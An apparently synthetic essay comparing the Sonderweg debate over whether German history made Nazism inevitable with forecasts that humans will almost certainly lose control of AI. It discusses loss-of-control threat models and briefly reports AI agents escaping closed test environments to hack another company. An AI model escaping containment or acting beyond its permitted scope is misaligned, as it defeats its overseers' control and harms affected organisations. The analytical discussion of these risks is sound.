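# The Sonderweg Debate and Claims That Loss of Control of AI Is Nearly Certain

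## What the Sonderweg thesis is and why it bears on forecasts about AI

*Sonderweg* is German for "special path". Since 1945 historians have mostly used the word for the critical thesis that Germany diverged from Western countries in ways that helped Nazism to power. Defenders pointed to factors such as a weak parliament, a powerful landed nobility and an army outside civilian control. Opponents accused them of reading history backwards by starting from Hitler and picking out whatever in the previous century seemed to lead to him. This dispute, which was fiercest in the 1970s and 1980s, is known as the Sonderweg debate.

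Researchers are now having a similar debate about artificial intelligence. Some argue that if AI development continues on its current path, people will almost certainly lose control of the systems they build. Others think the danger is real but the outcome is open. It is hard to say whether the confident forecasters can fairly be accused of repeating the German historians' alleged mistake of treating one ending as the only possible one, because the historians were explaining a catastrophe that had happened and the forecasters are describing one that has not.

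### Germany from 1848 to 1933

In 1848 Germany was a loose confederation of states. Revolutions broke out across Europe that spring, and in May an elected parliament for all the German states met in Frankfurt to write a constitution for a united country. The king of Prussia, the strongest of the purely German states, rejected the constitution in April 1849, and the revolution failed. Unification came from above two decades later, when the Prussian minister Otto von Bismarck and the Prussian army brought most of the other states under Prussian leadership. The German Empire began on 18 January 1871.

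Men over 25 could vote for the Empire's parliament, the Reichstag. According to *The Empire (1871-1918)*, a history from the Bundestag, today's German parliament, laws and budgets normally needed the Reichstag's consent, but the Kaiser appointed the chancellor, who did not need a majority in the Reichstag. The Kaiser also commanded the army directly. Parliamentary government arrived only in October 1918, when Germany had all but lost the First World War, and a republic followed on 9 November.

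This was the Weimar Republic, named after the town where its founders adopted a constitution in 1919. From 1930 its chancellors had no majority and relied on the president's emergency decrees, according to the Bundestag. The Nazis did not win significant numbers of votes in national elections until September 1930, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, and they lost votes in November 1932. The former chancellor Franz von Papen then proposed a cabinet in which conservative ministers would control Hitler. President Paul von Hindenburg believed him, according to the Deutschlandmuseum's *The Nazi "seizure of power" Badge*, and appointed Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933.

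### From a boast to a diagnosis

The idea of a special German path is older than the catastrophe now associated with it. Everett (2015), in *The Genesis of the Sonderweg*, finds it among the artists and essayists of the 1920s, but many educated Germans were already proud of it in the late nineteenth century. In Everett's account, they believed that Germany had found a middle way between the materialism of the Western democracies and the autocracy of the Russian tsars, and that its state reformed society without waiting for pressure from below.

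During the First World War, this pride became propaganda. Pulzer (2003), in *Special Paths or Main Roads?*, a lecture on two centuries of argument about the subject, quotes the economist Werner Sombart, who thought the war would settle whether Britain's commercial spirit or Germany's heroic one was stronger. Scholars in Britain and France largely agreed that Germany was different, but saw the difference as a fault. Oxford's modern historians, for instance, presented the war as a contest between reason of state and the rule of law.

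After 1945 Germans eventually accepted the hostile verdict too. Scholars who had fled Hitler for the United States did much to shape the critical version. Kocka (2018), in *Looking Back on the Sonderweg*, points out that they virtually owed their survival to the difference between Germany and the United States. In West Germany the historians Fritz Fischer and Hans-Ulrich Wehler took up the argument in the 1960s and 1970s. By the 1980s, in Pulzer's judgement, it had become an essential part of how West Germans taught one another about politics. People who held the view seldom used the word "Sonderweg". Kocka, who holds it himself, remarks that critics have always used the word much more than sympathisers have.

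### Inevitable, or only more likely

The Sonderweg thesis has a strong and a moderate version. The strong version is that German history made Nazism inevitable. The English historian A. J. P. Taylor came close to this in 1945, when he presented Hitler's regime as the natural outcome of centuries of German development. The moderate version is that long-run conditions made the collapse of German democracy more likely. Kocka defends a form of this version and calls the idea of a straight line "from Luther to Hitler" untenable. He thinks the long-run conditions explain Weimar's weakness and collapse better than they explain why the Nazis won.

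An example with invented numbers shows how far apart the moderate and strong theses are. Suppose a new democracy in an ordinary Western country had a 10 percent chance of collapsing between the wars, and Germany's peculiarities raised that chance to 40 percent. The moderate thesis would be true, and the peculiarities would deserve a large place in any explanation of 1933. But the republic would still have been more likely to survive than to fall, and the strong thesis requires a chance of collapse close to 100 percent.

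A claim of inevitability also needs a date. Fritz Stern, one of the émigré historians, thought that by 1932 the collapse of Weimar had become inevitable but Hitler's triumph had not, according to a review in The New York Review of Books. His claim about the republic is strong, but it is far easier to defend for 1932 than for 1848 or 1871, because most disasters look unavoidable from a late enough starting point.

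*Germany's "Special Paths"* (Marcuse, 2006), notes for a university lecture, matches each explanation of Nazism with the policy it implied for the defeated country. If Germans had been obedient and militarist since Luther, they needed a long occupation. If the cause was unification by Bismarck and the old elites, the occupiers needed to purge the army and civil service and reform the institutions. Some German historians preferred to think of Nazism as a "factory accident" in an otherwise admirable history, which implied that the occupiers could leave soon.

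### What it means to read history backwards

The defeat of the liberals in 1848 is the standard example. According to Feuchtwanger's summary of the thesis in *The Peculiar Course of German History*, that defeat and Bismarck's later "revolution from above" left the Prussian monarchy's powers largely intact, while monarchies elsewhere were becoming constitutional or giving way to republics. The thesis connects these events to Hitler's rise to power in 1933. But nobody in 1848 could have known that would happen. As far as the liberals at Frankfurt could tell, their sons might win back the parliament and constitution they had lost. According to Everett, critics complain that the Sonderweg view treats every episode of the past 250 years as leading to the Third Reich.

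People in 1848 did not know what would follow, but that does not refute the claim that the revolution's defeat weakened German democracy eighty years later. Cigarettes damaged smokers' lungs in 1900 even though smokers did not know it. The ignorance of people in 1848 does show that the evidence they had, taken alone, did not single out 1933 from the many other futures then possible, and that historians single it out because they know what came next.

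That knowledge can influence historians' interpretations more than it should. In a 1944 lecture, the historian Lewis Namier called the liberals of 1848 forerunners of Hitler because of their attitude to Poles and Czechs. Historians have thus treated both the liberals' defeat and the liberals themselves as steps towards Hitler. Both readings could be right, but when historians link both sides of an event to the same outcome, their knowledge of that outcome probably explains part of the link.

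Pulzer thinks the special-path thesis is partly right, at least about how Germans thought about the state, and he denies that Auschwitz was mere chance. But he grants that the continuities historians find depend on whether they start from 1890, 1914, 1945 or 2002. German historians of the early twentieth century wanted to justify the Empire, so they did not count its founding as a turn away from the West. Most of their successors after 1945 thought its founding was part of the problem.

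### What the AI forecasters claim

The AI dispute also has loose terms. *Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. *Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct, stop or replace AI systems that shape their future. Misalignment need not end in loss of control, since developers who notice it may still be able to retrain the system or switch it off. AI disasters can also happen without misalignment. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) separates accidents and deliberate misuse from the danger that AI systems adopt goals that go against human interests. A terrorist using an obedient AI to build a weapon would be a case of misuse.

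The *near-certainty claim* is that loss of control has a probability above about 90 percent if AI development continues on its current course. Its best-known defenders are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose argument is about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every kind of thinking. Because the claim is conditional, someone can accept it and still be hopeful if they expect governments to change course in time.

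Many people who are very frightened of AI do not claim that loss of control is nearly certain. *The Perfect Apocalypse* (Bryant, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?*, by the historian Garton Ash (2026), reports that Elon Musk sees a 10 to 20 percent chance that robots will kill everyone. It also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of the field, as saying "My intuition is, we're toast". That sounds like near-certainty, but the remark includes no number and Hinton calls it an intuition. Hubinger's and Musk's figures are for extinction, which is narrower than loss of control because people might lose control of AI and survive. Either man could therefore give a higher figure for loss of control.

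A claim that loss of control is nearly certain needs more evidence than a claim that the risk is high. Someone who puts the chance at 15 percent, or odds of 15 to 85, already thinks the risk is high, since most people would refuse to board an aeroplane with a much smaller chance of crashing. To reach 90 percent, or odds of 9 to 1, this person would need evidence about 51 times as likely to turn up in a world heading for loss of control as in one that is not. Evidence that AI is dangerous may fall well short of that, and an argument against near-certainty may leave the 15 percent estimate unchanged.

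The near-certainty claim resembles the strong Sonderweg thesis in form, because in both, one outcome has a probability close to 1, given certain conditions. The weaker claim that present methods of building AI make loss of control more likely is closer to the moderate thesis, and critics of inevitability have much less to say against it.

### Explaining the past and forecasting the future

No historian or AI researcher appears to have compared the Sonderweg debate with AI forecasts, so this report treats the comparison as an open question. In related work, *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) criticises the story that superintelligence is bound to come and that only its makers can keep humanity safe from it. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) comes closest to the comparison. It divides people who expect AI to transform society into a strong camp, who think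 the transformation is inevitable, and a weak camp, who think it is likely. Its example of the strong camp is the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who argued in 1983 that one could be surer of the coming transformation than of the technical steps that would bring it about. Its example of the weak camp is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who thought the outcome depended on present trends continuing and on superintelligence being feasible, both of which he considered likely but not guaranteed.

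Fisher and Severini call Vinge's position teleological, meaning that it describes earlier events as if they were directed towards a later result. Critics usually make the same charge against the Sonderweg thesis. But Fisher and Severini deliberately leave aside whether the transformation Vinge predicts would be good or bad, so their argument does not settle anything about loss of control.

Despite their similar form, the two cases differ in that a historian of Weimar knows how the story ended and asks why, while an AI forecaster in 2026, like the Frankfurt liberals, does not know the ending. The forecaster therefore cannot be guilty of hindsight in the literal sense, but the predicted event may never occur. Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, recalls that the political scientist Hans Morgenthau declared in 1979 that the world was moving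 "ineluctably" towards a nuclear third world war. The example is a fair warning about confident prophets, but Mueller picked forecasts that failed, so we cannot infer from them how often such forecasts come true. A warning can also help to prevent the event it predicts, since governments and AI companies, unlike Hindenburg, can still change what they do.

So if the historians' objection applies to AI, it must apply in an altered form, and whether it does depends on three questions. One is the psychological question of whether vividly imagining a catastrophe distorts judgement the way knowing about a real one does. Bryant relates that in July 2026 about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to stay inside closed test environments hacked into another company. Someone already sure that catastrophe is coming will see this as a step towards it, while someone who isn't sure may see a serious security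 failure and wait to learn what people do about it.

The next question, a logical one, is when a trend, or an end point that many different routes lead to, justifies being sure of an outcome for AI without knowing how it will come about. Forecasters are sometimes right to have that kind of confidence, as when they predict that an ice cube on a warm table will melt. The remaining question is factual, about what AI systems and the people in charge of them did in 2025 and 2026.

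## The case that long-run conditions led Germany to Nazism

The strong version of the Sonderweg thesis is largely a product of the war against Hitler. In 1941 the American political scientist William McGovern published *From Luther to Hitler*. A. J. P. Taylor wrote *The Course of German History* in 1944 and admitted he would not have written it but for the war. For Taylor the decisive year was 1848, when German history "reached its turning-point and failed to turn". He argued that the revolution discredited conservative ideas when it first succeeded and liberal ones when it failed, which left Germans with nothing to believe in but force.

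This version is easy to attack. Sweden and Denmark were at least as Lutheran as Prussia, yet both were democracies in the 1930s. A national character that had existed for centuries also cannot explain why the Weimar Republic fell in 1933 rather than in 1923, the year of hyperinflation and Hitler's attempted coup. A reviewer in *International Affairs* complained that Taylor, by treating the Nazis as a normal German development, nearly made them respectable.

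A better, narrower case rests on particular institutions of the German Empire and how each later weakened the Weimar Republic. Hans-Ulrich Wehler made this case most forcefully.

### Wehler's account of the Empire

Wehler published *Das Deutsche Kaiserreich 1871–1918* ("The German Empire") in 1973. The short book grew out of lectures and became required reading for younger scholars, according to *Hans-Ulrich Wehler (1931–2014)* (2014), a memorial in the journal *Central European History*. He argued that Germany had modernised only in part. Its economy was dynamic, but its politics and social values lagged behind, and the old elite used its power to keep them there. His argument relies mainly on five conditions: unification from above, a parliament that could not choose the government, powerful landowners, an unreformed bureaucracy and a weak middle class.

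Because Bismarck and the Prussian army had united Germany, many Germans credited the monarchy and the army with creating their nation. Bismarck then held the new state together partly by treating Catholics, Poles and Social Democrats as its enemies, a method Wehler called "negative integration". Both legacies hurt the Weimar Republic. Its founders took power as Germany was defeated in 1918 and had to accept the peace terms, while nationalists spread the lie that people at home had betrayed an unbeaten army. The largest party supporting the republic was the Social Democrats, whom conservatives had long regarded as traitors.

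Wehler called the Empire's political system "pseudo-constitutionalism". Because the Kaiser chose the chancellor, the parties in the Reichstag could block a budget but never had to form a government. They therefore had little reason to compromise, and did better by pressing the demands of their own supporters, whether Catholics, factory workers or grain farmers, and leaving somebody else to reconcile them. From 1919 much the same parties, several of them under new names, had to govern in coalitions. In March 1930 the last government with a majority broke up over contributions to unemployment insurance. Power then passed to the elected president, whose emergency powers gave him a role much like the Kaiser's.

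The landowners in this argument are the Junkers, nobles with large estates in eastern Prussia. Until 1918 Prussia, the largest German state, gave more weight in its own elections to the votes of people who paid more tax, which helped the Junkers dominate it. Nationally they worked with heavy industry, which also had much to lose from reform. The revolution of 1918 ended their voting privileges, but they kept their land and their place in the officer corps, and from 1925 the president, Paul von Hindenburg, was from a Junker family. In 1932 landowners helped turn Hindenburg against his chancellor, Heinrich Brüning, whose government planned to settle small farmers on bankrupt estates. Eight months after Brüning fell, Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor. According to a review of Wehler's later history of German society, *Deutsche Gesellschaftsgeschichte*, Wehler still insisted that a "cartel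 of traditional power elites" had lifted Hitler into office.

The bureaucracy was old and powerful, and no successful revolution had ever challenged it. The revolution of November 1918 removed the Kaiser but left most of his officials and judges in office, and many of them disliked the republic they now served. This endangered the republic, because its courts could be lenient with people who tried to overthrow it. After Hitler's attempted coup in 1923, a Munich court gave him five years in prison, the minimum sentence for treason, and he was free in less than nine months.

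According to the Sonderweg thesis, the German middle class failed to win parliamentary government, as a confident middle class had done elsewhere in the West. It supposedly admired the nobility, coveted titles and reserve officers' commissions, and feared the workers more than it resented the Kaiser. Historians call this "feudalisation". The idea was meant to explain why Weimar had no solid liberal centre. The two liberal parties did collapse, falling from about 23 percent of the vote in January 1919 to about 2 percent in July 1932. But the large liberal vote in 1919 shows that the middle class had not simply inherited a dislike of liberals, and later research found German businessmen no closer to the nobility than businessmen in much of Europe.

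Wehler also argued that the Empire's own structure had helped to cause the defeat that others blame for Weimar's troubles. He thought the Empire's leaders had acquired colonies and built a battle fleet partly to distract Germans from the lack of reform at home, and that in 1914 they gambled on war as a "flight forward" from domestic conflict. His argument depends on this explanation of the war, and other West German historians, such as Andreas Hillgruber and Klaus Hildebrand, thought he gave domestic politics far too much weight in foreign policy.

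The evidence for Wehler's argument is strongest for the years closest to 1933. Hindenburg, Papen and the men around them put Hitler in office, and they came from the circles Wehler described. It is much harder to show that the institutions of 1871 made such men likely to still be in charge sixty years later. Critics also accused Wehler of foreshortening German history and neglecting evidence against his argument. He answered that he had wanted to set out clear hypotheses for others to argue with.

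### Why a historian may start from 1933

Wehler openly worked backwards from 1933, searching the previous century for what had made it possible. Critics of the Sonderweg thesis object to this method. Kocka replies that the thesis makes sense only as an answer to the comparative question of why Germany became a fascist dictatorship in the crisis between the wars when other Western countries did not.

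Anyone who wants to explain an event has to start from it. A doctor investigating food poisoning in one family begins with the illness and asks what the family ate. If she stopped there, she might blame the bread just because they ate it before they fell ill. So she also asks the neighbours. If the whole street ate the same bread and nobody else is sick, she can probably rule it out. Kocka compares Germany with other Western countries for the same reason, and in an essay on method he calls comparison indispensable for historians who ask causal questions.

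Comparing Germany with other countries makes it legitimate to start from Nazism and look back for its causes, because the comparison can rule out a suspected cause. Some writers have blamed Nazism on the contradictions of capitalism or the perils of modern life. Kocka finds neither convincing as a major cause, since Britain and the United States were at least as capitalist and as modern as Germany but did not become fascist. The same test can count against the Sonderweg thesis, as it did when historians compared the German middle class with middle classes elsewhere.

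The conclusion depends heavily on which countries the historian compares with Germany. Kocka grants that the German middle class looks strong beside those of eastern and southeastern Europe, where democracies usually gave way to dictatorships between the wars. A historian who begins with the whole continent may decide that the survival of democracy in Britain needs explaining more than its collapse in Germany. Germany also differed from Britain and the United States in several ways at once. It had a Prussian nobility and a weak parliament, but it had also lost a world war and been through hyperinflation. Comparing Germany with those two countries therefore cannot show which of these differences led to Nazism.

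Kocka argues that long-run conditions worked together with short-run causes, such as the defeat of 1918 and Hitler's personality, and with international ones, such as the crisis of capitalism. He therefore thinks the long-run conditions explain Weimar's weakness better than the Nazis' victory. The Empire's legacy can help to explain why coalitions broke down, why judges and officers did little for the republic and why power ended up with Hindenburg, an old field marshal. Taken alone, it would lead us to expect a dictatorship of generals and landowners, which is closer to what Papen wanted than to the Nazi regime. It does much less to explain how the Nazis rose from 2.6 percent of the vote in 1928 to 37 percent in July 1932, for which the Depression is the obvious candidate.

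AI forecasters cannot use Kocka's defence because no society has built superintelligence. Nobody can compare societies that kept control of it with societies that lost control to check whether the conditions that worry the forecasters determine the outcome.

### Medieval pogroms and Nazi votes

Historians who compare countries have only a few cases. In *Persecution Perpetuated* (2012), the economists Voigtländer and Voth instead compared hundreds of German towns to study one possible long-run condition, hatred of Jews.

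When the Black Death reached Germany, many Christians accused Jews of poisoning the wells. Between 1348 and 1350, people in many towns murdered the Jewish inhabitants, but in other towns they did not. The economists Voigtländer and Voth found 325 towns that had Jewish communities both then and in the 1920s and that have clear medieval records. Pogroms had taken place in 235 of them, or 72 percent. They then looked at how people in the same towns behaved nearly six centuries later, after another disaster, the defeat of 1918, had made violence against Jews more likely across the country.

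| Measure | Towns without a pogrom in 1348–50 | Towns with a pogrom in 1348–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Towns with a pogrom in the 1920s | 1.1% | 8.2% |
| Vote for the DVFP, a radical antisemitic party, May 1924 | 7.2% | 8.4% |
| Nazi vote, May 1928 | 2.7% | 4.0% |
| Letters to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer*, per 10,000 inhabitants | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Synagogues damaged or destroyed in November 1938 | 79.1% | 93.8% |
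| Deportations, per 100 Jews living there in 1933 | 24.2 | 35.6 |

The towns with medieval pogroms were worse on every measure. Because the towns might have differed in other ways, Voigtländer and Voth controlled for population and the shares of Protestants and Jews, and still found a gap of 1.4 percentage points in the 1928 Nazi vote. They also compared each town with the two nearest towns that had the opposite medieval history, typically about 20 miles away. In 1928 the Nazis won 8.1 percent of the vote in Wertheim, which had a pogrom during the plague, and 1.6 percent in Königheim, 6.4 miles away, which had none.

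To check whether towns with a medieval pogrom were just more right-wing, Voigtländer and Voth compared votes for the nationalist DNVP and the DVFP, a party formed by several of the DNVP's loudest antisemites after it expelled them in 1922. The two parties had similar programmes, but the DVFP was much more hostile to Jews. In 1924 the DNVP did worse in towns with a medieval pogrom, by about 2.7 percentage points, and the DVFP seems to have done better there. We would expect this if the towns differed specifically in antisemitism.

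The hatred seems to have survived even though Jewish communities had largely disappeared from Germany by 1550. Voigtländer and Voth suspect that parents passed it on to their children in small towns where few people moved in or out. The link was weaker in cities that had grown quickly or depended on long-distance trade.

The size of the effect is easy to exaggerate. The records cover pogroms in the 1920s for 320 of the towns. Pogroms occurred in only 19 of the 232 towns that had attacked their Jews during the plague, and in one of the 88 that had not. One more case among the 88 would have lowered the ratio between the two rates from about seven to under four.

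The economist Morgan Kelly raises a more general objection, that places near one another tend to be alike. Suppose that most towns in one region had pogroms in 1349, and that the region later voted for the Nazis for some unrelated reason, such as the state of its farms. A standard statistical test would count this one coincidence as dozens of separate confirmations. In *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, Kelly (2019) looked at 27 studies that trace modern outcomes to the distant past. For each one, he replaced the historical variable with random numbers, arranged so that neighbouring places had similar values. In the pogrom study, the random numbers explained the outcome better than the actual pogroms did in 53 percent of simulations, the worst result of any study in his comparison.

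Kelly tested only one leading result from each paper and stressed that he was not trying to disprove any of them. The original paper also contains a partial answer to him, a comparison of towns 20 miles apart. Such towns usually share a region, so the comparison removes much of the resemblance he worries about, and the effect still appeared. Some resemblance may remain, because neighboring pairs of towns can also be alike.

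The pogrom study did better in a later paper with the same title, Conley and Kelly's *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2024). They took 30 such studies and first allowed for simple geographical trends, such as a steady change from north to south. About a third of the results then stopped being statistically significant. The pogrom result's p-value stayed at 0.012, meaning that if there were no link, a result this strong would turn up about once in eighty tries. But this check kept the original method of calculating the margin of error. With a stricter method, only two of the 30 studies were significant at the usual 5 percent level. That casts doubt on this kind of research as a whole, though Conley and Kelly point out that an effect can be real even if the data are too poor to measure it. In *Understanding Persistence*, Kelly likewise found that the effects in 25 studies typically shrank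 by more than half once he allowed for geographical trends. Economic historians have also questioned the historical data behind the pogrom study. Voigtländer and Voth published a reply in 2022, which their critics said left most of the points unanswered.

It is reasonable to believe, though not certain, that some German towns stayed more hostile to Jews than others for centuries, but this gives the Sonderweg thesis little support. Wehler's argument was about elites and institutions, and Voigtländer and Voth found no sign that institutions had sustained the hatred. They compared German towns with one another, which cannot show why Germany turned fascist and France did not. The link with the Nazi vote had also weakened by 1930 and vanished by 1933, when the party had millions of new voters and had toned down its antisemitism. Medieval hatred may help to predict who supported Hitler when he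 was a fringe politician, but Voigtländer and Voth do not think it won him enough votes to take power.

### The fear of excusing the past

The historians who built the Sonderweg thesis also had personal and political reasons for caring about it. In 1925, at 21, Hans Rosenberg wrote in a letter that Germany's future depended on his own generation and that this could make one a pessimist. *Descent of the Sonderweg* (Hagen, 1991) recounts that the Nazis drove him into exile before he was thirty, and that a great many people his age applauded. Rosenberg went on to study the Prussian past, and by the early 1960s he was teaching at Berkeley, where Wehler came to know him and adopted much of his critical view of the Junkers.

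Wehler was born in 1931, and as a boy he helped pull burnt bodies from the rubble of Cologne after air raids. When he became a historian, many of his older colleagues still saw Nazism as a "factory accident", and Wehler thought this view was complacent and dangerous. If they were right, the judges, officers, officials and professors who had served Hitler had little to explain.

The same fear returned in 1986, in the *Historikerstreit*, or historians' dispute. The philosopher Ernst Nolte claimed that the Soviet labour camps were causally connected to the Nazi extermination camps, which he described as a kind of overreaction. Wehler was one of his fiercest opponents, because an explanation that began in Russia seemed to him to excuse Germany.

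The Sonderweg thesis also offered hope, because if Germany had left the Western path, it could return. Kocka thinks West Germany did so step by step after 1945. Many of the thesis's supporters saw it as part of the work of building a democratic country, and he believes this helps explain why they defended it so vigorously.

All of this gave Wehler's side a reason to look for continuities and to suspect the motives of anyone who found fewer of them. Historians who had been adults under Hitler had an equally good reason to overlook continuities. Neither motive shows that the thesis is false. Wehler wanted to hold the old elites responsible, and the strong version of the thesis would have defeated that purpose. If German history had made Nazism inevitable, Hindenburg and Papen could not have prevented it and would be hard to blame. Wehler needed conditions that made Nazism likely but still left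 those men a choice.

### What Kocka gave up and what he kept

By 2018 Kocka had conceded that the feudalisation argument had lost much of its force, since the line between nobles and the middle class was if anything sharper in the German Empire than in Britain or France. He also accepted that research had changed the picture of the Empire as a more or less doomed authoritarian relic, and he called it problematic to assume that there is a normal path from which a country can depart. Wehler had moved in the same direction. His treatment of the Empire, Kocka notes, was far more nuanced in 1995 than in 1973.

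The thesis has declined partly for reasons other than errors in it. Kocka observes that historians have become less interested in how the Nazis came to power and more interested in what they did with it, especially in the Holocaust. The thesis's account of the political structure of the 1870s was never meant to explain how the regime became steadily more violent after 1933. "The West" also now seems a less reliable standard than it did to scholars whom the United States had saved.

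Kocka still asks why Germany became a fascist dictatorship when comparable countries did not, and he still thinks long-run conditions are part of the answer. In his view, historians have narrowed the Sonderweg thesis without disproving it. He now prefers to call it an "approach" because he does not want to tie it to fixed results. But an approach cannot be wrong in the way a thesis can, so a critic may fairly ask what evidence would make him drop it. Historians found that the German middle class was not so different from its Western counterparts. Kocka's own method suggests that finding the same for the Empire's parliament, bureaucracy and landowners would be such evidence, because no German peculiarities would remain to explain the dictatorship.

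## The case that Nazism was not settled in advance

In 1980 two young British historians, David Blackbourn and Geoff Eley, published a short book in German attacking what they called the myths of German historical writing. It helped lead to some of the findings that made Kocka retreat. An expanded English version, *The Peculiarities of German History*, followed in 1984. Blackbourn and Eley mainly disputed the belief that Germany went wrong because it never had a proper "bourgeois revolution", in which the business and professional middle class takes power from the nobility.

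### The revolution Germany was supposed to have missed

In the Sonderweg account, Britain and France had successful middle-class revolutions, while Germany's failed in 1848. Blackbourn and Eley replied that no country had ever had the revolution Germany was supposed to have missed. A 1986 review in The New York Review of Books sets out Blackbourn's view that European middle classes seldom governed and never governed alone. In his view, their strength came from the capitalist economy and from their dominance in civil society, for example in voluntary associations. Britain was not a model democracy either. In 1914 about four in ten British men still could not vote in parliamentary elections, while German men over 25 had been able to vote for the Reichstag since 1871.

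Blackbourn and Eley also thought Germany had had its own revolution, which *The Peculiarities of German History*, a 1985 History Today review of their book, calls "silent". It freed property, business and public associations from old restrictions. Eley described Bismarck's unification as a "bourgeois revolution from above", because it created the laws and political conditions that capitalism needed. A manufacturer in 1880 could sell his goods from Hamburg to Munich in a single currency and count on the police during a strike. He had little reason to risk these advantages for a stronger parliament in which the Social Democrats might one day have a majority. If this is right, historians can explain why he left politics to Bismarck without assuming that the German middle class was unusually timid.

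Both reviewers admired the book but were not fully convinced. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books complained that Blackbourn and Eley passed over the French revolution of 1830, Britain's Reform Act of 1832 and its repeal of the Corn Laws, all of which looked very much like middle-class victories. He also doubted some of their evidence for the power of the German middle class. They mention the crowds who cheered the radical poet Georg Herwegh on his tour of Germany in 1842, but Prussia promptly expelled him.

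A reviewer in History Today objected, more damagingly, that many of Blackbourn and Eley's examples came from outside Prussia, the state where the Junkers were strongest. If Prussia is given its proper weight, the reviewer argued, Wehler was right that a powerless Reichstag, the legal position of workers and the state's readiness to use force set the Empire apart from Victorian Britain. The reviewer added that Japan, Italy and Spain, which also had "silent" revolutions, all later developed some form of fascism. Perhaps a quiet revolution left the old political structures too rigid to cope with a large workers' movement.

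Blackbourn and Eley were right that historians had compared Germany with an idealised Britain, which would make any real country look peculiar. But historians can give up the idea of a normal path and still compare Germany with the real Britain, where a government that lost the confidence of the Commons had to resign or call an election.

### Eley's own structural explanation

The book delighted German conservatives, who hoped it would rid them of Wehler's thesis, and angered Wehler and his allies. The allies replied that nobody could explain the coming of Nazism without the Sonderweg model, according to *Le « Sonderweg » de l'histoire allemande* (1983), an article on the quarrel. The German edition contained almost nothing about Nazism. In the English edition, Blackbourn and Eley made clear that they saw Nazism as continuous with earlier German history, as Grebing and von der Brelie-Lewien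 point out in *Debatte um den „Deutschen Sonderweg“*, a German university course on the debate. They disagreed with Wehler about which parts of that history mattered.

Wehler had blamed holdovers from before the industrial age, but Eley looked to the most modern parts of German society. He thought big industrialists opposed unions and democracy because they ran huge firms that dominated their markets, and that admiration for the Junkers had little to do with it. In an earlier book, *Reshaping the German Right*, he had argued that the nationalist leagues, which campaigned for a bigger navy and more colonies, gave a voice to lower-middle-class people who resented local notables for shutting them out of politics. He rejected the view that the Empire's elites simply manipulated the leagues. On his account, the elites did not control the nationalist movement and were reckless to ally themselves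 with it.

In an interview with the Greek journal Σύγχρονα Θέματα, Eley says that the radicalisation of the right before 1914 made German fascism possible later, but that he deliberately avoided treating Nazism as already on its way in 1914. He calls the First World War, the upheavals of 1917 to 1923 and the crisis of 1929 to 1933 absolutely decisive. In *What is Fascism and Where does it Come From?* (2021), he argues that fascism prospered when the state could no longer run the economy or hold society together, and when parliament and the parties were also paralysed.

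Kocka points out that Britain and the United States were just as capitalist as Germany but never became fascist, which counts against explanations of this kind. The Depression strengthens his point. Doerr, Gissler and colleagues note in *Financial Crises and Political Radicalization* that the United States was the only other major industrial country with a slump as severe as Germany's, yet Americans elected Franklin Roosevelt in 1932.

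This is a good objection to blaming big business as such, since America had plenty of it. It is weaker against the rest of Eley's account, because the United States had not lost a war or been through a revolution in 1918. But Eley still has to explain why the crisis paralysed the German state so thoroughly, and Wehler could answer that its parties had never learned to govern together. Both explanations can be partly true. Neither treats Nazism as an accident, so someone can reject the Sonderweg thesis without believing that Hitler came to power by bad luck.

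### How aristocratic were German businessmen?

Blackbourn and Eley's doubts about the German middle class led other historians to check the feudalisation argument. The argument had always been comparative, even when historians wrote only about Germany, because it implied that German businessmen imitated the nobility more than businessmen elsewhere did. Historians could test this by comparing whom businessmen married, whether they bought country estates and what careers their sons chose.

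Kocka cites an essay by Hartmut Kaelble on how feudal the Empire's entrepreneurs were and a book by Dolores Augustine on the wealthy business class. He also edited, with Allan Mitchell, the results of a large project at Bielefeld in 1986 and 1987 that compared middle classes across nineteenth-century Europe. Together this research showed that the nobility probably had no more influence on rich German businessmen than on their counterparts in many other parts of Europe. Accepting a title did not make a Ruhr industrialist unusually feudal, since so many brewers in Britain became lords that people joked about "the beerage".

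Kocka deserves credit for helping to produce evidence against a thesis he supported. He agrees that Blackbourn and Eley's criticism helped prompt the Bielefeld project.

The 1986 reviewer had a reply to this finding too, based on the order of events. Rich businessmen and nobles mixed in every country, but he argued that in Britain and France the middle class had already shown its political strength, while in Germany the mixing followed a string of political defeats. Two businessmen with the same country house and title might therefore have very different amounts of influence over their governments. This reply defends the claim that the German middle class was politically weak, but not the claim that admiration for the nobility made it weak. The remaining argument is mostly about institutions. In a 2003 article, Hartwin Spenkuch placed Prussia's political system at the core of the Sonderweg.

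### Nipperdey's several Germanys

The Munich historian Thomas Nipperdey objected to choosing 1933 as the point from which to look back. In a 1978 essay, he accepted that historians should ask how Nazism was connected with earlier German history. But the Empire was also the past of the Weimar Republic and of the Federal Republic founded in 1949, and historians who look back from either republic will notice other things about it. The Empire introduced compulsory health insurance for many workers in 1883, and its civil code, in force since 1900, is still the basis of German private law. The Social Democrats, who became a mass party under the Kaiser, have produced four chancellors of the Federal Republic. If Hitler had never come to power, historians might now be tracing a fairly smooth path from Bismarck's insurance laws to a modern welfare state.

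Nipperdey wanted historians to ask at each point which alternatives people had. Grebing and von der Brelie-Lewien report that he especially disliked accounts of Weimar written only from its end, which make the republic look hopeless from the beginning. Henry Turner, an American historian of Nazism, made the same point about 1866, when Prussia beat Austria at Königgrätz and won control of northern Germany. According to the Washington Examiner's *Hitler Could Have Been Stopped*, he taught his students that if Prussian reinforcements had arrived slightly later, Prussia might not have dominated a united Germany, or might at least have dominated it less.

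Grebing and von der Brelie-Lewien reply in part that no serious supporter of the Sonderweg thesis had flatly claimed that Weimar was doomed. But they concede that the thesis suggested as much and discouraged research that pointed the other way. They also think historians may legitimately write some German history, but not all of it, with an eye to 1933.

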